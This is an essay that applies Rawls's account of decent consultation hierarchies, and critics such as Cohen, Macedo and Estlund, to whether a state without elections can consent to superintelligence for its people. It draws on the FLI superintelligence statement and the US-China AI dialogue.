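# Can a State Without Elections Consent to Superintelligence for Its People? Rawls's Decent Consultation Hierarchies and Their Critics

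## The question of who can consent to superintelligence for a people

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". FLI's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists among the early signatories the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and, from opposite sides of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The copy on FLI's website is dated March 2026, but the forum user plex (2025) had already linked to the statement on 22 October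 2025, in *Statement on Superintelligence*.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, one of the signatories, reprints the context paragraph accompanying the demand. That paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The announcement's looser definition requires the system to beat all humans only at "most" cognitive tasks, which a developer could achieve well before meeting the stricter definition.

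The signatories give no test for either condition, and the second, strong public buy-in, is vaguer. They do not say which public has to agree. It might be the people of the country where the developer works, or everyone the system could harm, which on their own account of the danger is everyone alive. They also do not say how strong the buy-in must be, or whether a survey, a referendum or an act of a legislature would establish it. Nor do they say whether a government may give it for its people or the people must give it themselves.

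The announcement does not settle these points. In it, Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about the future, while another passage criticizes companies for going ahead without "broad public consent". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, says that AI developers never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that FLI did, but FLI polled only Americans, who are a small part of humanity. In that national poll, 64% wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Having a say in a decision, consenting to it and answering a poll about it are also different things.

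Critics immediately noticed the vagueness. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected that any worked-out version of the demand "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour" (thezvi records both remarks). His reply is a fair defence of a first public statement, but a weaker defence of leaving the conditions for ending the ban vague. A legislature can start a ban with the clear cases and argue about the margins later, but to end this one, somebody has to decide on a particular day whether the public has bought in. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such a standard. Whether that is right depends almost entirely on what buy-in is and who can give it.

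### China and the talks with Washington

Ball also objected that, without coordination between countries, someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible. He thinks a world body strong enough to prevent this would be worse. Someone who disagrees with him about the world body can still accept his first claim, because a ban that binds only American and European companies leaves Chinese companies free to continue.

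China is the obvious case because it is close to the lead in AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as putting China "probably many years behind", though he was talking about chips. On either estimate, an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, or to permit it on certain terms, would achieve little unless China signed it.

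China holds no election in which voters could remove the national government, which makes the FLI statement's second condition, public buy-in, hard to apply there. If only a vote can express buy-in, then 1.4 billion people cannot give it under their present institutions, and the prohibition either stays for good or ends without their consent. If the government's word is enough, then the condition requires only an official signature, and it is hard to see what the public has contributed. The same difficulty arises for every other state without elections, but few of them have an AI industry that could make the question urgent.

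The Chinese and American governments have started to talk about AI, but hardly about who can consent to superintelligence. In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments on AI, and called the countries "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The commerce ministry's spokesman said that a first conversation took place as part of the September trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's later state visit to Washington, the two sides announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

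The American name for these talks is misleading. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. Beijing's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, which falls short of adopting the term. So the dialogue is not a negotiation over superintelligence in FLI's sense. The analysts VOA interviewed expected it to deal with accidents and attacks, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computer systems, and even there the basic terms were unsettled. Before the November meeting, Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect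 from US-China AI safety talks* whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the hotline.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A day later Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that relies on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump told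 reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had just declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether officials also held the promised November round as a separate session. The presidents expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Before Shenzhen, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told The Straits Times that anything like an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing that happened there gives much reason to disagree. The two sides have a promise to keep talking and a military understanding that rests on one side's description of a conversation. Neither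 bans or permits superintelligence, and the reported agenda does not include the question of what either public has agreed to.

### Three things "legitimate" can mean

If such a treaty were ever proposed, someone would ask whether China's government could legitimately sign it. People use "legitimately" in at least three senses, and the answer depends a good deal on which one they mean.

They may mean standing, a society's claim to be treated by other societies as an equal member of the international order. A man may think the family next door runs its household badly, but he has no right to run it for them, and if he wants the shared hedge cut, he has to ask. Other countries owe the same restraint to a society with standing, so they must negotiate with it rather than dictate terms.

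They may instead mean political authority, a government's right to impose duties that its members are morally obliged to obey. Employers have a small version of this. If a hospital manager puts a nurse on the night shift, the nurse ought to turn up even if she thinks the rota is poor. If Beijing has political authority in this matter and bans work on superintelligence, a Chinese engineer who carries on in secret acts wrongly, regardless of the penalty she risks.

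Authority to consent is a government's right to accept a risk or give up a claim for its members, so that the acceptance counts as theirs. The hospital manager can set the nurse's hours, but he has no such authority over her, so he cannot sign the consent form for her operation. Her sister can, if the nurse has given her a medical power of attorney, and the nurse then counts as having accepted the risk herself. A government with this kind of authority over superintelligence could accept its risks for a whole population. If things went badly, citizens could still object that the government had chosen foolishly, but not that someone had forced the risk on them without their agreement.

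A government can have standing among other states, authority to govern, or authority to consent to risks for its people without having the others. A citizen can consistently believe that her government may tax her but may not enrol her in a drug trial. A foreign minister can treat Beijing as an equal in negotiations and have no view on whether it speaks for the Chinese people when it accepts a danger on their behalf. An argument that a people has agreed to superintelligence because its government has standing to negotiate therefore needs a further premise linking standing to authority to consent. Much of the disagreement over states without elections is about whether anyone can supply that premise.

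### Consent, acquiescence and approval

"Buy-in" is similarly vague. In its strongest sense it means consent, an act by which someone who is free to refuse, and who knows roughly what she is agreeing to, permits others to do what they could not rightly do before. It can also mean acquiescence, which is only the absence of resistance. A tenant who pays a higher rent without complaint may think it fair, fear eviction, or not have read the letter announcing it.

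Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI of roughly human ability across the board) because people would otherwise be angry and stop the work. thezvi quotes the remark, which is one former employee's recollection and weak evidence of company policy. But it describes an effort to secure acquiescence, which requires only that the public not stand in the way.

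Approval in a poll does not amount to consent. Even if a survey found that nine in ten patients think well of an operation, a surgeon could not operate on any of them on that basis, because they have only reported an attitude, not given permission. Similarly, opposition in a poll is not a formal refusal. Polls are still useful as evidence, and a government that claims its people's consent needs to explain the discrepancy if most of them tell pollsters they are opposed.

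These distinctions matter more where there are no elections. If people expect to be punished for dissent, an observer can learn very little from their silence, and perhaps not much more from their answers to a pollster. It remains open whether some procedure other than a vote could produce consent in the full sense.

### Rawls and the four positions

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher best known for *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an account of what citizens of a democracy owe one another. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal democracies should accept as equals certain societies that hold no democratic elections but consult their members through representative groups. This is the best-known philosophical case for taking consultation without a vote seriously.

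Rawls was not writing about AI, and there appears to be no published work that applies his category directly to superintelligence. The step from one to the other is an application of his ideas, and he might not have accepted it. There are four main positions on whether a government without elections could consent to superintelligence for its people:

- Consultation is enough, so a government can consent for its people if it hears them through representative groups, allows dissent and gives reasoned replies.
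- Only democratic authorization counts, which means a process in which all adults have equal votes and can remove those who decide.
- Competent government is enough, so rulers who hold office because of their ability and virtue may accept the risk for everyone else.
- Some risks are beyond what any government, elected or not, may accept on its people's behalf.

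## How Rawls describes a decent society that consults its members

The view that consultation is enough takes its idea of consultation from about twenty pages of Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Rawls asks what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal democracy should follow, and which societies unlike itself it should accept as equals. He describes a "decent" society to show how far this acceptance should extend, not to recommend governing without elections. He says little about some details that matter to the question of consent.

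Rawls writes of "peoples" rather than states because he wants actors with a moral character. In the traditional view, a state may go to war for its own interests and treat its population as it likes. A people claims neither power. It offers other peoples terms it sincerely thinks they could accept, and keeps to those terms even when it could gain by breaking them.

### The five types of society

Rawls sorts domestic societies into five types:

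- Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies whose citizens have equal basic rights.
- Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, secure human rights and give their members a substantial role in political decisions.
- Outlaw states treat war as an acceptable way to advance their interests, or violate the human rights of people under their rule.
- Burdened societies have a history, an economy or social conditions that make a liberal or decent regime very hard to achieve.
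- Benevolent absolutisms honour human rights but deny their members any meaningful part in political decisions.

Rawls calls liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered", which makes them full members of the Society of Peoples. A benevolent absolutism is not well-ordered, although it may be peaceful and treat its population kindly. It has the right to defend itself, as does any society that is not aggressive and honours human rights, but Rawls says little else in its favour. He writes in one place that such regimes honour human rights and in another that they honour "most" of them, so they may also differ slightly from decent peoples in which rights they honour. The difference he stresses is that a benevolent absolutism gives its members no real part in political decisions. A government that ended poverty, kept its courts honest and left every religion in peace would still be a benevolent absolutism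 if it denied its members that role.

Rawls uses the term "decent hierarchical peoples" for decent peoples that give their members a part in political decisions by consulting them. He allows that other kinds of decent peoples may exist but does not describe them. The philosopher Joshua Cohen later expressed a similar idea more generally, as a standard of collective self-determination that requires less than democracy.

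### The criteria of decency

Rawls sets two criteria for a decent people, and the second has three parts, so in practice there are four requirements. First, the society must have no aggressive aims and must pursue its ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. A religion may shape its government and social policy, but if the society seeks wider influence, it must do so in ways that respect the independence of other societies and the liberties within them. Rawls contrasts this with the leading European states during the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

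Its law must also secure human rights for all its members. Those Rawls names are:

- life, including the means of subsistence and security;
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, with enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
- personal property;
- formal equality, so that the law treats similar cases alike.

A decent people need not give all its members equal liberty of conscience. One religion may dominate the state, and certain offices may be open only to its believers, so long as nobody persecutes the other religions. Because of this inequality, a decent people must let its members emigrate and should help them do so.

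Rawls keeps his list of human rights short because he wants rights that no one could dismiss as peculiarly Western, and he defends them as conditions of any social cooperation. Under a regime that regularly violates them, he argues, people obey commands backed by force, as slaves do, rather than cooperate. In a footnote, he counts Articles 3 to 18 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation, and adds the rights behind the conventions against genocide and apartheid. He reads the statement in Article 1 that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights as an expression of liberal aspirations.

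Rawls's list of human rights stops at Article 18 of the Universal Declaration, so it leaves out freedom of opinion and expression (Article 19) and freedom of peaceful assembly and association (Article 20). In *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Shang (2021) takes the omission to be deliberate and thinks it damages the whole account, because the case for respecting a decent society relies so heavily on its members' being able to dissent. An earlier essay by Rawls (1993), also called *The Law of Peoples*, supports that reading. Rawls says there that individuals in such a society lack the free speech of liberal citizens, though as members of associations they may dissent at some point in the consultation.

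Shang's worry seems right, and it would be especially serious for a subject like superintelligence. People who cannot publish or read independent accounts of a danger will have little to tell their representatives about it.

Rawls also requires the law to impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory. He adapts this requirement from the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who distinguished a system of law from a set of commands enforced by coercion. Members of a decent people know right from wrong as their society understands it, and they recognize their legal duties as fitting their common good idea of justice, the shared view of everyone's important interests that guides the law. They need only see themselves as responsible, cooperating members of their groups, not as free and equal citizens.

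Finally, judges and other officials must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law is guided by that idea of the common good. A judge fails this test if she enforces decrees that she privately thinks serve only the ruling family. A judge who sincerely believes in the decrees also fails it if the police routinely torture prisoners, because Rawls holds that nobody can reasonably believe the law serves everyone's good when the regime systematically violates the rights it assigns to all. Officials must show their belief by publicly defending the state's orders in the courts.

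Rawls sets out and explains these requirements without deriving them from a definition of decency, since he says there isn't one. He conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept a people that met them, and the reader has to judge whether he is right. In 1993 he presented respect for human rights as a consequence of the requirements on law and officials. By 1999 he had made it a separate requirement, which is safer because it no longer has to follow from the others.

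### How the consultation works

A state with honest officials and just laws could still leave all decisions to a closed group, so Rawls requires its legal system to include a decent consultation hierarchy. This is a family of representative bodies that take part in an established procedure and look after the important interests of all members of the people. Samuel Freeman's chapter "The Law of Peoples", in his book *Rawls*, treats this as a separate condition of decency, alongside peacefulness, a common good idea of justice, and human rights.

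In this procedure, every person belongs to an association, a corporation or an estate (an old term for a social order, such as the clergy or the nobility), and a body in the hierarchy represents each group. A fisherman, for example, would reach the government through the body that represents fishermen rather than as an individual voter. To explain why a society might prefer this, Rawls draws on the German philosopher Hegel, who complained in 1817 that direct suffrage brought citizens onto the scene as "isolated atoms". On this view, people who vote individually come to think mainly about their private economic concerns, while people who take part through their groups keep the wider interests of political life in mind. Rawls presents this as something a decent people might believe, without saying that he believes it himself.

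A decent society may include some voting. Rawls mentions the "voting members" of the groups, and in a later summary he says that "elected bodies" represent them. He does not say who votes in these elections or how often they are held. A decent people could apparently hold regular elections within its groups but no election that could remove the national government.

Members have a right to express political dissent at some point in the procedure, often when their group chooses its representatives. The government must then take the dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials may not refuse to listen on the ground that the dissenters are incompetent or cannot understand the issue. If they did, Rawls says, the result would be a paternalistic regime and not a decent consultation hierarchy. A ministry therefore could not dismiss fishermen's objections to superintelligence by saying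 that fishermen know nothing about machine learning.

Dissenters do not have to accept the government's reply. They may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied, and the government then owes them a fuller reply. Suppose fishermen object that a new port will ruin their grounds, and the ministry answers that the country needs the trade. The fishermen can respond that this answer ignored their livelihoods, and the ministry then has to address that.

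Dissent must, however, stay within "the basic framework of the common good idea of justice". The fishermen may argue that the port goes against the common good as their society understands it. It is less clear whether they may argue for a different understanding of the common good. Rawls expects dissent to change that understanding gradually, so he cannot have meant this limit to be very tight, but he does not say who decides when someone has crossed it.

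The procedure also gives dissenters no means of winning. They cannot veto decisions or dismiss the rulers. The government owes them only reasons, and must give new ones each time they show that the earlier ones fell short. This is more than most petitioners get, but it is hard to say whether it amounts to a substantial political role. Kreide (2002), reviewing the book in *John Rawls on International Justice*, found it unclear what such a role could mean without free elections. Freeman says that a decent society may give its members no political rights at all. He presumably means equal individual rights like the vote, since Rawls's definition of "decent" includes a right of citizens to play a substantial role in political decisions, "say through associations and groups". Even so, a careful reader can get the impression that the role is slight, and Rawls did little to prevent this.

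The procedure also constrains how rulers pursue any common aim their people may have, meaning something the whole society tries to achieve. Rawls says the government may pursue such an aim only as far as the steps of consultation allow, and may not simply maximize it. If a decent people made leadership in AI its common aim (the example is not Rawls's), its rulers could not skip consultation to move faster.

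Rawls also worries about members whom a society has long oppressed, such as women. The bodies that represent them might be full of people who have never shared their situation. He suggests that a majority of each body's members should come from those whose rights the society has violated. The consultation must be set up to stop these violations, and a hierarchy that leaves them in place is not decent.

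### Kazanistan

Rawls invents an idealized Islamic people called Kazanistan to show that such a society is at least imaginable. It does not separate church and state. Its theologians interpret jihad in a spiritual and moral sense, and its rulers, unlike most Muslim rulers in his telling, have never sought an empire. Members of other religions practise without fear and have a flourishing cultural life. These minorities descend from people the country conquered long ago or admitted as immigrants, and they have remained loyal because the majority has treated them fairly. Non-Muslims can serve in the higher ranks of the army.

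Rawls imagines that Kazanistan has reformed its consultation hierarchy from time to time to make it more sensitive to its people's needs, and that the hierarchy comes close to meeting six guidelines:

1. The rulers consult all groups.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. A body represents each group, and at least some of that body's members come from the group and share its fundamental interests.
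4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views and claims of every body they have consulted, and judges and other officials must explain and justify the decision if called upon.
5. The decision should follow a conception of Kazanistan's special priorities, one of which is to establish a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. Those priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the society should state explicitly the fair terms on which its groups cooperate.

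The bodies meet in assemblies, where representatives raise objections to government policy and members of the government have to answer. Rawls supposes that such dissent has already led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, after the judges agreed that the existing norms did not fit the society's common good idea of justice. This is his only example of successful dissent, and the reform happens because the judges accept the argument, whether or not the women have any power to insist on it.

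Rawls's guidelines cover who must have a hearing in much more detail than what follows from it. He gives no rule for weighing a large group against a small one, and he does not say what happens if nearly all the consulted bodies object and the rulers go ahead anyway. On a plain reading, the rulers would then owe only a better explanation.

Rawls writes that only Muslims in Kazanistan can hold the upper positions of political authority and influence the government's main decisions, including foreign affairs. Taken literally, this conflicts with the fourth guideline, under which consultation with each body may influence the outcome, because some of those bodies represent non-Muslims. He probably means that non-Muslims can speak and receive an answer but cannot hold the offices with the power to decide. A treaty on superintelligence would be a matter of foreign affairs, so Kazanistan's Christians,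 for example, would be consulted on it and bear its risks but have no part in the final decision. The country would still be decent by Rawls's criteria.

### Why liberal peoples should accept decent ones

For Rawls, tolerating a society means both refraining from military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change its ways and recognizing it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples. Members have rights and obligations, including an obligation to give other peoples public reasons for their actions.

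Part of Rawls's argument is a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives agree on principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides the facts they could use to favour their own side. Rawls first used it in *A Theory of Justice* to find principles for a single democratic society. *The Law of Peoples* applies it to relations between societies, as the earlier book had done in outline and the 1993 essay at more length. The representatives now act for whole peoples, and they do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, or the extent of its natural resources.

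He starts with liberal peoples only, and argues that their representatives would accept eight largely traditional principles. Peoples are free and independent, keep their treaties, deal with one another as equals and do not intervene in one another's affairs. They fight only in self-defence, honour human rights, observe limits on how they wage war, and assist peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime. The representatives debate how to interpret these principles, rather than choosing among rival ones as they did in the domestic case.

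Rawls then runs the same exercise for decent hierarchical peoples and concludes that their representatives would adopt the same eight principles. These peoples do not wage aggressive war, so their representatives respect the integrity of other peoples and can accept an equal starting position as fair. These peoples also hold a common good idea of justice, so their representatives want to protect their human rights, security and independence. The representatives also value trade and accept that peoples should help one another in times of need.

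Kreide wonders why Rawls needed two rounds instead of one that included all the peoples. Freeman suggests that Rawls may have wanted to avoid any appearance of a bargain in which liberal peoples overlook illiberal practices in return for some concession. With separate rounds, the liberal peoples agree on the eight principles for a world of only liberal societies before anyone has to make allowances for the others.

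Rawls argues that a people can claim equal treatment from other peoples even if it does not treat its own members as equals. He compares peoples to churches and universities. A government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a policy question, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. It can also treat universities as equals, although only some let every undergraduate vote for the president. These examples do not show that a group's leaders may accept any risk they like for the people below them, and Rawls does not use them for that.

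Rawls does not apply the original position to the domestic justice of a decent hierarchical people because, he says, it is a liberal idea that requires equal parties. The hypothetical agreement on the eight principles is therefore only between peoples. No one asks at any stage, even hypothetically, whether Kazanistan's non-Muslims would accept their place in that society.

Some liberals argue that because non-liberal societies fail to treat persons as free and equal, other countries may always impose some form of sanction on them. Rawls objects that this inference assumes what the liberal has to prove. He thinks that refusing to respect decent peoples would wound their self-respect and that of their members and leave bitterness, and that only strong reasons could justify it. A decent people does not give others such reasons, because it protects human rights and hears its members.

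Rawls also values self-determination. He thinks it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, and that decent societies should have the chance to decide their own future. He even says that liberal governments should not offer decent peoples subsidies to become more liberal, though private citizens may raise money for that purpose. Freeman adds that citizens of liberal societies may still criticize or boycott a decent society, because the duty to refrain from hostile pressure falls on their government.

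Shang quotes an example from the philosopher David Reidy about England and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, when women in both countries still lacked the vote. If standing required full democratic rights, neither country would have had a right against other states that wanted to force it to let women vote. Most people would find that hard to accept, even those who think women should have had the vote much sooner. Their reluctance suggests that a seriously unjust society can still have a claim to correct its own injustice.

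Rawls expected that decent societies would often reform themselves, since their members can dissent, their officials have to answer, and the answers may change over time. Because he believed that liberal democracy is superior to other forms of society, he thought liberal peoples could be patient. He predicted that a decent people may be more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions if it receives due respect than if it faces threats, but he offered little evidence for this beyond the reforms he imagined in Kazanistan. Critics have charged that such patience condones the oppressive use of state power. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* tries to answer this charge.

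### What Rawls concedes

Rawls never says that a decent society is fully just, and he does not claim that even Kazanistan is perfectly just. By liberal principles, a decent society "clearly does not treat its members equally". In the 1993 essay, Rawls had called such societies "well-ordered and just" and their consultation a "just consultation hierarchy". His later term, "decent", is both a lower standard and weaker praise. Freeman says that a decent society that is not liberal is unjust, but that liberal peoples should still tolerate it.

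Rawls also does not claim that a decent hierarchical people exists. He calls his remarks about them "conceptual", meaning that he is asking whether we can imagine such a society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed. He adds that no reasonably just democracy exists either, by a high enough standard. Freeman knows of no existing society that fits the description, although Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, proposes Oman, Qatar and Singapore as candidates. Rawls does think it reasonable to suppose that a society like Kazanistan might exist, and notes that the Ottoman Empire tolerated Jews and Christians. He calls something like Kazanistan the best we can realistically hope for, a view that Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, rejects as too pessimistic.

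Rawls makes a further concession that could undo much of his account. Some writers hold that, in practice, only full democratic and liberal rights prevent human rights violations. Rawls says this "may be true" and does not argue against it. He grants that "the case for liberal democracy is made" if history, supported by social and political theory, shows that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive. In that case, Kazanistan would remain imaginable, but nobody designing a real government could count on getting it. Rawls also says that a decent government is viable only if its rulers do not let themselves be corrupted, whether by favouring the rich or by enjoying power for its own sake. The only safeguards he gives are the duty to explain themselves and judges whom, as far as he tells us, the public cannot remove.

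In a footnote on Islamic political institutions, Rawls remarks that the purpose of consultation was often to let the Caliph obtain a commitment of loyalty from his subjects or find out how strong the opposition was. An assembly that a ruler calls for those reasons could look much like Kazanistan's from the outside, with representatives of every group making speeches. To tell whether it was the kind of consultation Rawls had in mind, an observer would have to find out whether officials answered objections on their merits and whether the people who objected could do so again.

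## The case that consultation is enough

Philosophers who defend decent societies usually argue that other countries should treat these societies as equals and that the societies' members have a duty to obey the law. Neither claim implies that a government without elections can consent to a grave danger on its people's behalf. Showing that would require adding a step to these philosophers' arguments. The arguments are better than a reader who distrusts the word "hierarchy" might expect, but the added step is hard to defend.

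### Cohen's three conditions

Cohen, in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, answers no, although he thinks justice requires every country to be democratic. He treats human rights as a smaller and more urgent set of standards. Every political society owes them to everyone, and a violation gives outsiders grounds for reproach or, in extreme cases, for sanctions and intervention. A society could therefore respect every human right and still be unjust. The urgent standards do include collective self-determination, for which Cohen sets three conditions:

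1. Binding decisions come from a political process in which everyone who has to comply is represented, with all their differing interests and opinions, and the decisions remain answerable to that process.
2. Everyone has a right to dissent from those decisions and to appeal against them.
3. The government normally explains its decisions in public and justifies them by a conception of the common good of the whole society.

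A government can meet these conditions without being democratic. Cohen allows a society to organize representation by territory, by function or by the groups people are born into, and to give some groups' interests extra weight. The society may also reserve public office for followers of an official religion. Each group may choose its representatives separately, without competition between parties. Rawls's imaginary country of Kazanistan could probably meet the conditions.

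Cohen's standard is stricter than Rawls's in two ways that matter for superintelligence. Rawls asks the rulers to weigh what the groups tell them, while Cohen wants the decision to result from the process that represents those groups. Cohen also adds a right of expression to Rawls's list of human rights, because people cannot determine anything collectively without one. Anyone defending consultation about a technical danger would do better to use Cohen's version, in which fishermen or teachers can read and publish criticism before their representatives speak for them.

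### Unjust but beyond reproach

Cohen gives three arguments against demanding that such a society become democratic. The first appeals to self-determination. He imagines a society that meets the three conditions and, partly for that reason, does not grossly violate anyone's fundamental interests. Democratic ideas also have little place in this society's culture and history. He argues that the value of self-determination then counts against requiring equal political rights, even if justice demands them. The argument is stronger if the society also provides decent health care, education and economic security, because the society can then answer the charge that "self-determination" is a euphemism for one group's domination of the rest.

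A government could make the second supposition true by suppressing democratic ideas, and people's weak attachment to those ideas would then be no reason to respect its arrangements. Cohen's conditions give some protection because they require freedom to dissent. An observer would have to check that people had been free to advocate democracy before concluding anything from their lack of interest in it.

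His second argument concerns political obligation. Most people accept that they ought to obey some laws that are not fully just, so a legal system can bind its members without being just. Cohen thinks it must attend to their good, reasonably interpreted, to do so. If the members ought to comply with their institutions, outsiders surely may not use force to change them. He is more cautious about milder pressure, and asks only that outsiders be somewhat reluctant to apply it. That seems right, since a citizen can have a duty to pay a tax and still welcome foreign support for her campaign against it.

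The third argument is about toleration. Reasonable people disagree about justice, so Cohen thinks a tolerant person will hold other societies to a less demanding standard than her own full view of justice. The standard should belong to what he calls global public reason, a body of values and principles that people from different traditions can reasonably be expected to share. A principle does not qualify just by being true. Cohen believes that persons are free and equal, for example, but he thinks a view can be reasonable without including this idea. A society that meets the shared standard may be "unjust but beyond reproach".

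Cohen considers the objection that countries without democracy have suffered terrible wars, famines and tyrannies. He replies that these countries usually lacked much else too. The economist Amartya Sen observed that democracies do not have famines, and cited the Chinese famine after the Great Leap Forward. But China then also lacked collective self-determination, the rule of law and protection for speech, so it is hard to know how much the absence of democracy was to blame. Cohen's point is fair, but it also limits what he can claim for his own standard, because if few societies have had collective self-determination without democracy, nobody knows how well it would prevent such disasters.

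What toleration implies depends on whether it requires more than refraining from force. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, thinks the value of self-determination best explains why Rawls's list of human rights is so short. But he notes that Rawls moves between an idea of toleration that only rules out coercion and one that also requires recognizing the decent society as an equal in good standing. Katzer concludes that the reasons no longer clearly favour the short list once one asks whether outsiders may always enforce human rights by coercion.

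His distinction also matters for consent. A foreign government could invite Kazanistan to every negotiation, keep every treaty with it and still say that Kazanistan's signature does not show strong public buy-in. Kazanistan's rulers might resent the remark, but the foreign government would not have coerced them or denied their country's standing. So even if Cohen and Rawls are right about toleration, other countries do not have to accept a decent government's word as its people's consent.

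### Mistakes that belong to a people

A more promising basis for consent is the idea that a self-governing people owns its decisions. In *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, Macedo (2004) defends Rawls on this ground and rejects the more common defence, which appeals to the world's diversity of cultures. He says this diversity is only a fact, and one that authoritarians find convenient. His example is Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who claimed to speak for Asian values when he rejected Western ideas of rights. Macedo thinks a non-liberal society earns respect when it includes all its groups in politics and gives dissenters, minorities and the worst-off a voice that rulers genuinely respond to. The people's mistakes are then "theirs to make", a phrase he credits to Arthur Applbaum.

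This defence comes closest to the claim that consultation is enough. A mistake that belongs to a people is something they did, not merely something that happened to them. Macedo points out that earthquakes are a matter of luck but building codes are not, because a people can decide how to prepare. He also notes that political communities may draft young adults to fight and possibly die for the common defence. A defender of consultation could say that superintelligence is another danger for which a self-governing people decides how to prepare, and that the people is responsible for the result.

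Macedo, however, asks what other peoples owe to a self-governing one. He uses the idea of ownership to explain why they should not interfere and why wealthy peoples have only limited duties to less wealthy ones. This does not settle whether a member who objected all along must regard the mistake as hers. Macedo also says that the right to self-rule deserves respect so long as "all of them" are ruling. He thinks an established religion is compatible with this if it is tolerant and responsive. A Christian in Kazanistan, who can speak in the assembly but can never hold high office, might disagree.

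In *Liberal Associationism and the Rights of States*, Estlund argues for non-interference by describing a family called the Kazans. The women do the cooking and cleaning, the parents shout, and the three grown children have to come to church. There is no abuse. The children could leave, though they would find it hard to manage on their own. Some neighbours want a law giving every adult in a household an equal vote on its decisions. Estlund is troubled by the family's sexism but still thinks the town should leave them alone.

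He argues that this need not put the group above the individual. A liberal can insist that a political order be justified to each individual by reasons that individual has, and still accept that some of the rights it creates belong to groups. Freedom from interference includes the freedom to decide wrongly, and this applies to a family or a state as much as to a person who wrongly stays home from church.

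Estlund claims only a right against interference, and his example suggests why a power to consent would need a separate defence. Suppose Stan Kazan listens to everyone at dinner and then agrees to let a quarry store explosives in the cellar, though his daughter has objected throughout. The town's duty to stay out of the family's housework does not turn her objection into consent. If anything, Estlund's view makes it harder to infer a member's consent from the group's. If the right to decide belongs to the family itself, and is not just shorthand for its members' rights, the family can exercise it without the daughter exercising any of hers.

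The philosopher Walter Riker takes decent societies seriously for a different reason. He thinks they would keep the peace. He regards them as constitutional republics like those Cicero, Machiavelli and Rousseau described. By "constitutional" he means that rulers and ruled share basic rules that limit power, whether or not anyone has written them down. Researchers have found that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states, and many people conclude that spreading democracy would spread peace. Riker argues that most of the usual explanations for this finding do not depend on elections as such and could apply to a decent society too. People whose needs are met and whose society is not humiliated have little reason to fight, and legal limits and public debate make it harder for a government to go to war quickly.

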